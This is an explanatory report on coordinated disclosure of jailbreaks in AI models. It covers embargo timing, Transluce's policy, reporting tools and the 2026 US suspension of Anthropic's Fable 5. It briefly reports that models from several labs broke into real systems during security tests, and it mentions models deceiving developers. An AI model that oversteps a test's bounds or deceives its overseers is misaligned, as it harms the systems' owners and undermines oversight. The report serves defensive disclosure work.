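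It is best to tell all affected developers on the same day and propose the same publication date to each. A company that hears three weeks late either has three weeks less to respond or makes the others wait. The researcher should state the date even if nobody asks. In the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or soon will, although organisations that receive reports consider this critical for deciding what to handle first.

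The parties also need to agree on how low a jailbreak's success rate must be for it to count as fixed. They could decide, for instance, that the original prompts must succeed in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts, and that the researcher will check this before publishing.

Companies that finish early can start using their fix right away, as long as they don't describe the technique. An early patch to ordinary software can be risky because attackers compare the new program with the old one to find the flaw, but a new filter on a company's own servers reveals much less.

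An embargo should end early if the technique leaks widely or many people are already misusing it. Secrecy then protects very little, and any developers the researcher overlooked need to know about the technique.

### Choosing the length

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on hosted models from companies A, B and C. (The numbers here are invented.) A needs two weeks to block it, B needs five and C needs eight. But C tends to put the work off and will use whatever time it gets. With no deadline, it would take 40 weeks.

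While the jailbreak is secret, each unfixed model causes one unit of expected harm a week, because somebody else may discover it. After publication, that rises to ten units a week. A fixed model causes none.

| Embargo | Harm while secret | Harm after publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 4 weeks | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 6 weeks | 13 | 20 | 33 |
| 8 weeks | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 16 weeks | 23 | 0 | 23 |
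| No deadline (40 weeks) | 47 | 0 | 47 |

With a six-week embargo, for example, A's model is unfixed for two weeks before publication, B's for five and C's for six, which comes to 13 units at one unit per week. C's model then stays unfixed for two weeks after publication, which adds 20 units at ten per week.

Eight weeks is best because it is the shortest period in which everyone can finish. Publishing four weeks too early adds 45 units of harm, while publishing eight weeks too late adds only 8, so a researcher who is unsure how long the slowest company needs should choose a somewhat longer period, provided it has a definite end. The example leaves out what defenders and other researchers would learn from publication, which is a reason to publish sooner.

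Suppose that C has not finished by week eight and asks for two more weeks. Publishing on time would cause 20 units of harm, and waiting would cause 2. Waiting looks much better, but it will look just as good the next time C asks. If the researcher always agrees, C learns that it can ignore her deadlines.

That matters if she will report other flaws to C later. Suppose C stops believing her deadlines and takes 16 weeks instead of 8 to fix each one. Each delay adds 8 units of harm, so three more reports add 24 units, more than the 18 she prevented by waiting. A lone researcher with a single finding should probably grant the extension. An organisation that reports flaws regularly has more reason to be strict, which fits CERT/CC's reluctance to keep extending embargoes.

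The researcher can also publish in stages. On the agreed date she could announce that a universal jailbreak exists and that A and B have fixed it but C has not, and withhold the method for another two weeks. If the announcement leads some readers to look for the technique and weekly harm rises from one unit to three, the harm over those two weeks is 6 units instead of 20, and C still faces public pressure.

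### When some of the models are open-weight

If the same jailbreak also works on D, an open-weight model, an embargo that lasts until every affected model is fixed will never end. The publication date should depend only on A, B and C, because people who want to misuse D have little need for a jailbreak.

Warning D's developer before publication still makes sense. The developer can use the time to train its next version against the technique, or postpone a release that is only weeks away. Companies that run D on their own servers can add filters for their customers. These measures don't affect someone with a private copy, who can also look for the same technique without any company noticing. That makes independent discovery during the embargo more likely.

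The problem is harder if a finding lets people do something with an open-weight model that they can't do with existing altered copies, such as recover dangerous knowledge the developer had tried to remove. If publication would cause one unit of harm every week from then on, waiting eight weeks would prevent eight units and leave all later harm unchanged. Because no publication date prevents that later harm, the researcher has to decide whether to publish the dangerous details at all. Meanwhile, the researcher can warn developers who are about to release similar models.

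### Transluce's disclosure policy

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, addresses these questions in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026). The policy aims to warn developers about serious flaws before the public learns of them, when that is likely to reduce harm. It also aims to keep Transluce free to publish its research and to maintain developers' incentives to fix problems.

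Transluce begins by deciding whether a finding is a security vulnerability or a behavioral flaw. A security vulnerability has to be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious people could exploit it to do concrete harm in the near term, and it would help them meaningfully.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

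Ordinary cybersecurity flaws generally qualify, as does what Transluce calls a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks and weaknesses related to offensive hacking or biology. Most other problems with a model's behaviour count as behavioral flaws, including flattery, deception, hate speech and responses that damage a user's mental health.

Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and, for publicly available systems, publishes within 60 days of telling them. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. In the worked example, C needs 56 days, so it could just meet this limit but would miss CERT/CC's 45-day deadline by 11 days.

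If Transluce reasonably believes that a vulnerability also affects other companies' systems, it may tell those companies and the platforms that host the affected models, but it does not commit to doing so. This permission is particularly useful for open-weight models that many platforms run. A firmer rule would require same-day notice to every developer Transluce believes is affected and set the same 60-day limit for all of them.

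Behavioral flaws have no fixed notice period. Transluce considers whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. For example, if a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in a mental health crisis, publicity can help those people choose a safer product while giving little help to anyone who wants to misuse the chatbot. In that case, advance notice might mainly give the company time to prepare its public response.

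Open-weight models are difficult to place in these categories. Transluce's examples of security vulnerabilities include a universal jailbreak of such a model, but the category requires a feasible fix, and existing copies of the model have none. Removing the model's refusals by fine-tuning fails the same requirement. Treating both case by case seems sensible because a 60-day wait would not lead to a repair, but Transluce's wording could be read differently.

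### The exceptions, and the standard behind the policy

One of Transluce's five exceptions allows it to withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as instructions for producing dangerous biological or chemical materials. It applies this exception especially to open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch, and it may give the developer more detail than the public.

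Transluce may withhold some attack prompts from the developer so that it can later check whether the developer has fixed the general weakness or only blocked the prompts it saw. A privacy exception lets Transluce remove sensitive personal information.

Transluce may give no advance notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbor, or that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers well. But if a researcher publishes a working jailbreak without warning, much of the harm falls on the public. In the worked example, publishing without notifying C would cause 80 units of harm from C's model alone, compared with 8 under an eight-week embargo. For a universal jailbreak, that is too much harm to accept in order to punish an uncooperative company, unless Transluce also withholds the method.

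The last exception covers binding agreements. Transluce sometimes evaluates systems with privileged access, and a non-disclosure agreement may prevent it from following its policy. It promises to follow the spirit of the policy as far as such agreements allow. The exception could weaken the 60-day limit considerably, since an evaluator with privileged access may be especially likely to find serious flaws.

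Transluce designed the policy to meet AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during their evaluations (requirement 5.4). The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published the standard in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page. The current version of the policy, 1.0, dates from August 2026.

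Some evaluators already use AEF-1 in their reports. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, cites the AEF-1 checklist in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and similar disclosures in METR's assessment of Anthropic. He focuses on conflicts of interest and argues that the standard has glaring loopholes. One of his objections, which also matters for embargoes, is that AEF-1 cannot deal with the influence of future access, because an evaluator may worry that a company won't invite it back.

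Such an evaluator might agree too readily when the company asks to postpone publication. A published 60-day limit makes this easier to notice, but only if the evaluator also publishes the date it notified the company.

### One issue and four announcements

A testing incident in 2026, though not a jailbreak, gives some idea of what happens when several companies learn of the same issue and each decides when to disclose it. In May, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests that the testing company Irregular ran. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had left the test systems connected to the internet although the models had been told they were in a simulation.

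Irregular says it notified the relevant companies in late July. The companies then disclosed the incidents separately over seven weeks, as Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. By August, journalists had connected the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to the same supplier. After *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems, Google confirmed it on 18 September. Irregular then confirmed that all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue.

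The last part of the delay did little to help the repair. Irregular said in September that it had resolved all known issues on its side weeks earlier (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google may have had other reasons to wait, such as investigating the incidents and contacting the companies its model had broken into. Google says it contacted them, but the public accounts don't establish when.

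Separate announcements also made the incident harder to understand. Constantin writes that for months news reports described it as a string of breakouts by different models at different companies. She argues that four companies independently losing control of their models would be evidence about what the models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment mainly raises questions about how the companies manage a supplier. A joint statement could have made the shared cause clear at the start.

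The companies could have agreed on a publication date soon after late July, since the public did not need to wait for four separate repairs. A standard 45-day embargo would have ended in the second week of September, before Google's confirmation but well after the first companies' announcements. A common date can delay the first announcement as well as bring forward the last, so it should be no later than the repair requires.

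Separate announcements of a jailbreak could have done more direct harm. If the first company had described a technique that kept working on another company's model for seven weeks, the harm would have been 70 units instead of 7, at the rates in the worked example.

### Standard reports and a coordination center

In 2025, 34 authors proposed a way to avoid such gaps. As Longpre and Appel summarise it, the plan begins with a standard flaw report. The report would list the system, the time of the test, how to reproduce the flaw, any policy it violates and tags to help recipients decide what to fix first. A researcher could then write one report instead of a different one for each company. Some organisations already collected similar information, so part of the task was to agree on a format.

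The authors also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to receive these reports and send them to everyone affected. Besides the developers, recipients could include companies that host models, build applications with them or supply their data. Government agencies and, eventually, the public would also receive reports. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the embargo and help handle requests to extend it.

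This would address the problem with C in the worked example. A lone researcher has little reason to refuse one extension, but a center that handles many reports has to protect its reputation for keeping deadlines. It would also know from earlier cases how long similar fixes usually take.

No such center was operating when Barton-Cooper and Gleave made a similar proposal in August 2026. The standard report has progressed further. On 1 July, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced FLARE-AI, a free tool whose code is public. Users first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool does not accept such material, since possessing it can be illegal, and directs users to the appropriate authorities.

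For other flaws, the user must fill in only six fields but can complete up to 30. Longpre and colleagues found that existing forms had between seven and 53 fields. FLARE-AI produces a report that other organisations' software can read. It also suggests who should receive the report, but the user decides. By default the tool keeps no copy, which reduces the risk of someone stealing a collection of unfixed jailbreaks from it.

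CERT/CC is one possible recipient, through its existing platform for software vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC specialists review each report from FLARE-AI and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue a public note and an identification number for the flaw. CERT/CC had already published a note about two jailbreaks in April 2025, so FLARE-AI mainly adds an easier way to send it reports.

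FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched. Zhu and colleagues said it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and that they were still building the other connections. The tool's designers had consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Several organisations committed to connecting their systems to it, but receiving a report doesn't oblige a company to act on it. Longpre and colleagues left it to future research to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or better coordination.

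Sending a report to many organisations also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking a jailbreak in any week (another invented number). If three companies know about it for eight weeks, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is

1 − 0.995^(3 × 8) ≈ 11%

If 12 organisations know, the chance is 1 − 0.995^(12 × 8), or about 38%. The researcher should therefore check the tool's suggested recipients before sending anything. These can include incident databases, which are useful for problems the public should know about but don't help fix a jailbreak that is still secret.

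### Sharing between companies, and a clearinghouse

Developers can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement among its members to share information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it regularly to share data on jailbreaks and ways to stop them, and to publish how much they use it.

Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member also reaches the others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of sharing. Confidentiality may partly explain this, but the finding gives researchers no reason to rely on the agreement. A developer outside the Forum might also hear nothing. For now, whoever finds a jailbreak should tell each affected company directly unless a coordinator agrees to do so.

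Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give this job to an independent clearinghouse, open all year. It would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair. During the embargo it would help companies share defences, for instance by securely storing examples for training their filters. Afterwards it would help the finder publish and would pay them a reward funded by the developers.

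They also want it to publish statistics on how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long the fixes take. This could keep some pressure on a slow company without revealing how any jailbreak works. If C regularly took 16 weeks while A and B took two and five, customers and governments could see the difference. But the figures would need context, because a company that attracts more testing may receive more reports even if its safeguards are better.

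The clearinghouse is still a proposal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider FLARE-AI a concrete first step towards it, and mention overlapping proposals from CNAS, the Frontier Model Forum, Guidelight and SecureBio. FLARE-AI delivers reports, but much of the harder work, such as grading them and enforcing deadlines, would need staff and the cooperation of competing companies.

The proposals also differ on whether people must identify themselves to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to verify the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak and to use limited non-disclosure agreements. That would help control dangerous answers, but it could deter people who fear a ban or a lawsuit. Longpre and Appel want developers to accept anonymous reports, and FLARE-AI lets people create one anonymously. A clearinghouse could reasonably accept a first report from anyone and check identities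 only before it pays a reward or shares confidential material.

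## When a government acts on a reported jailbreak

A government that hears of a jailbreak may act during the embargo meant to give developers time to fix it before the public learns of it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted the model following a private report that researchers at Amazon had jailbroken it. Anthropic took the model offline that night and restored it on 1 July.

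### From the launch to the suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work, could use it. Anyone could use Fable 5, so a jailbreak that defeated all of its cyber safeguards would have given an ordinary customer something close to Mythos 5.

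Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company expected people to find some jailbreaks because it doubted that any developer could make a model perfectly resistant. It aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or make them very hard to find, and to catch misuse quickly. It kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic itself had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

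Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 after its release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call arranged for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy added that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models worried him.

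Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, in addition to Jassy's call, at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning. It is also unclear whether Amazon began testing on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

The two sides give different accounts of Friday. A senior White House official, quoted by IAPP, called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., cited an unspecified national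 security threat, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

These accounts agree that the government asked Anthropic to act before ordering it to, and that the company had hours to respond rather than the weeks an embargo would normally allow. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

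### An export licence for using a model

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds given in the letter. The first is a 2018 law that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

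The order went beyond those countries to cover every foreign person, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

It is doubtful that that rule applies to using a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, and that someone who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights, design or code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. According to Mayer Brown, the department had also concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over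 remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked it.

The government could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing, because a skilled programmer can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, a week before the government withdrew it.

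The law fits open-weight models better because giving someone the weights probably releases the technology. But a restriction could not recall copies people had already downloaded, and the regulations exempt widely distributed software. This kind of order therefore works best in practice on hosted models, even though its legal basis is weakest there.

The procedure was also unusually quick. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that no other department had reviewed the decision, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but he said that "is informed" letters don't require their approval. Skipping their approval lets the government respond to a real emergency within a day, but it also means fewer people check the evidence first.

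### The dispute over severity

Anthropic already considered the jailbreak minor on the night of the order, more than two weeks before it published its full comparison with weaker models. In its statement, the company described the vulnerabilities as few, simple and previously known, and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Press accounts summarised by Mayer Brown made the jailbreak sound much worse. They said it gave access to capabilities that included finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working attack code.

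The difference may partly reflect officials' fear that someone else could obtain more than the researchers did. If a technique gets past a safeguard for a harmless task, a more skilled attacker might be able to extend it to a dangerous one. This worry was reasonable on the first day, but testers could investigate it. At the end of June, Anthropic reported that the technique had exposed none of the capabilities that set Mythos apart.

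The best outside evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, the security expert who introduced coordinated disclosure at Microsoft. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. She called the order hasty and misguided, and told Axios that the model had given the kind of help that defenders need. Anthropic chose to show her the paper, so she was not a random referee, but she knows the subject well and had read the paper, which most commentators had not.

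She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic trained a new filter that almost always blocks the reported technique, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which the company says could find the same vulnerabilities. So for the behaviour in Amazon's report, the fix took little away from attackers and made the service somewhat worse for everyone else. It may still have made the technique harder to adapt to something more dangerous.

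According to Fortune, Semafor cited unnamed sources who said officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The claim is unconfirmed, but if true, it would considerably strengthen the government's case for acting before anyone had established exactly what the technique could do.

### The terms of the return

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let some trusted partners, including organisations that defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards but stayed offline, presumably because the government could approve a short list of organisations more easily than hundreds of millions of customers.

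Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence for either model. In exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the company agreed to watch for security problems and deal with them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use.

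Anthropic says in its announcement that it will give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will also provide staff and computing power for joint research. It promises to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the appropriate officials, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response.

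Because of that last promise, a researcher who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic should assume that officials will hear about it too. Before June, a researcher could tell the company and decide separately whether to tell the government. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether it will pass on the finder's name, so a researcher who wants to stay anonymous should ask before sending anything.

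### Proportionate response or overreaction

People who think the suspension was proportionate can point to the model's unusual abilities. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the jailbreak or pausing access. The government could also reverse a suspension, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid.

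On the opposing view, the government punished a company for the kind of minor flaw that every model has. Anthropic warned that if the government withdrew a model whenever someone found a narrow jailbreak, developers would have to stop releasing models. The company had openly said that such jailbreaks were likely before any became known. The suspension also took a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems, while criminals could keep using other models. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to attack a machine with ransomware that same week.

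The case for suspending a model depends on what officials know at the time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that suspending a model causes its users 10 units of harm a day, and that a complete failure of its cyber safeguards would cause 1,000. If officials think there is a 5% chance that a report reveals such a failure, the expected harm from leaving the model online is 50 units a day, so they should suspend it. If testing then lowers their estimate to 0.5%, the expected harm falls to 5 units a day and they should restore it.

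By this reasoning, a suspension of a day or two could have been justified even though the jailbreak turned out to be minor, but eighteen days is much harder to defend. Anthropic had offered its comparison with other models on the first night, and the Commerce Department's own specialists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could check it. Training and testing the new filter took some of that time, but the government didn't need to wait for it if weaker models could already do the same things.

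The order's scope also didn't match the danger. American criminals could have used the jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals, yet the order restricted only foreigners. It also covered Mythos 5, even though that model's approved users didn't need to jailbreak Fable 5 because they already had access to the more dangerous capabilities.

That suggests the government was worried about more than Amazon's finding. Herrera and Nolan cite a report in *The Washington Post* that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, but Anthropic had given access to about 50 more, and officials suspected one of them of having links to China. The company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. S&P Global reports that Kessler told Congress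 the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risk of spreading the model.

If he was right, the jailbreak may have affected the timing of the government's action more than the decision to act, and it would be wrong to conclude that any narrow jailbreak can now get any model banned. But someone who finds a jailbreak usually can't know what else officials are worried about, and Amazon's researchers probably did not expect their test to lead to the model going offline worldwide.

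### What changed for people who disclose

The suspension gave developers a good reason to hear about jailbreaks before the government does, because a company that already has the report can answer officials' questions more quickly. Anthropic soon opened its cyber reporting channel and published a draft severity scale. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and that it would start deploying defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

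It also gave developers a reason to play down what they find. If a high severity grade can lead to a suspension, an employee who assigns that grade may put much of the company's revenue at risk. Anthropic's grade for the Amazon report was probably right, but the case makes independent grading more valuable because neither the developer nor an alarmed official is neutral.

Finders have more reason to hesitate before reporting a jailbreak. Amazon lost little compared with Anthropic, though the suspension hurt a company in which it had invested at least $13 billion, and some of its employees joked that it had "snitched". An independent researcher might worry that millions of users would blame them, or that defenders would lose a model they rely on. It is hard to find out how many people have kept quiet for these reasons, because they leave no record.

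It usually makes more sense for a researcher to choose carefully whom to tell first and what to include than to tell no one, since silence leaves the model vulnerable and somebody else may find the same jailbreak. Suppose that telling officials directly would do 100 units of good by getting a jailbreak fixed sooner, and that an unnecessary suspension would do 1,000 units of harm (invented numbers again). Telling them is worthwhile only if the chance of causing such a suspension is below 10%. For a narrow jailbreak that the developer is already fixing, the benefit is small and the researcher can leave officials out. For a universal jailbreak that the developer has ignored, the benefit could be many times larger, and a suspension might well be necessary.

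A finder can also reduce the chance of an overreaction by running the same requests on two or three other public models. The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about whether weaker models could do the same things. A report that includes this comparison is more useful to the developer and harder for others to exaggerate when they pass it on.

The June case also raises the question of whether the government will treat companies consistently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August that the most recent universal jailbreak of an advanced model had been used to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. If officials suspended models based only on how severe a jailbreak was, that finding would have been a better reason to act than Amazon's narrow one.

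A developer could also exploit such a system by taking a jailbreak it finds in a competitor's model straight to the government, hoping for a suspension. There is no public evidence that anyone did this in June. A rule that finders must normally notify the model's developer first, as Amazon did, would make it less tempting.

### Legal duties to report safeguard failures

Most laws that require AI developers to report problems apply after something has gone badly wrong, so they usually don't cover a jailbreak that a researcher demonstrates privately.

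The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. It defines these incidents by their consequences, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice accept a broader duty to update the safety report they give the AI Office if something materially undermines their argument that a model's risks are acceptable. A universal jailbreak of a model like Fable 5 could well do that, but the narrow one Amazon found probably would not.

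California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, deaths or injuries after somebody steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It doesn't cover a jailbreak that has harmed nobody. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days.

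President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global. That threat makes the arrangement voluntary mainly in name. Britain has also relied on voluntary cooperation, as when the AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 before its launch.

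| Rule or commitment | Must the developer report a jailbreak that has harmed nobody? | What it offers an outside finder |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Generally no | No specific protection |
| EU code of practice, for signatories | Possibly, if it undermines the case for the model's safety | A promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules |
| California's SB 53 | Generally no | A way to report incidents to the state |
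| US executive order of June 2026 | No | No specific protection |
| Anthropic's commitments of June 2026 | Yes, if it is significant | None mentioned |
| British voluntary cooperation | No general duty | No specific protection |

SB 53 comes closest to giving outsiders their own way to report jailbreaks to the government. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, and these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. But a jailbreak without victims doesn't count as a critical safety incident, whoever reports it. The law's whistleblower protections cover only certain employees of the developer, so independent researchers can't rely on them.

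These rules do little to restrict finders directly, but contracts restrict them more. For example, under the non-disclosure agreement for Anthropic's biological bounty, the company can report a participant's jailbreak to officials, but the participant may not be free to explain it to them.
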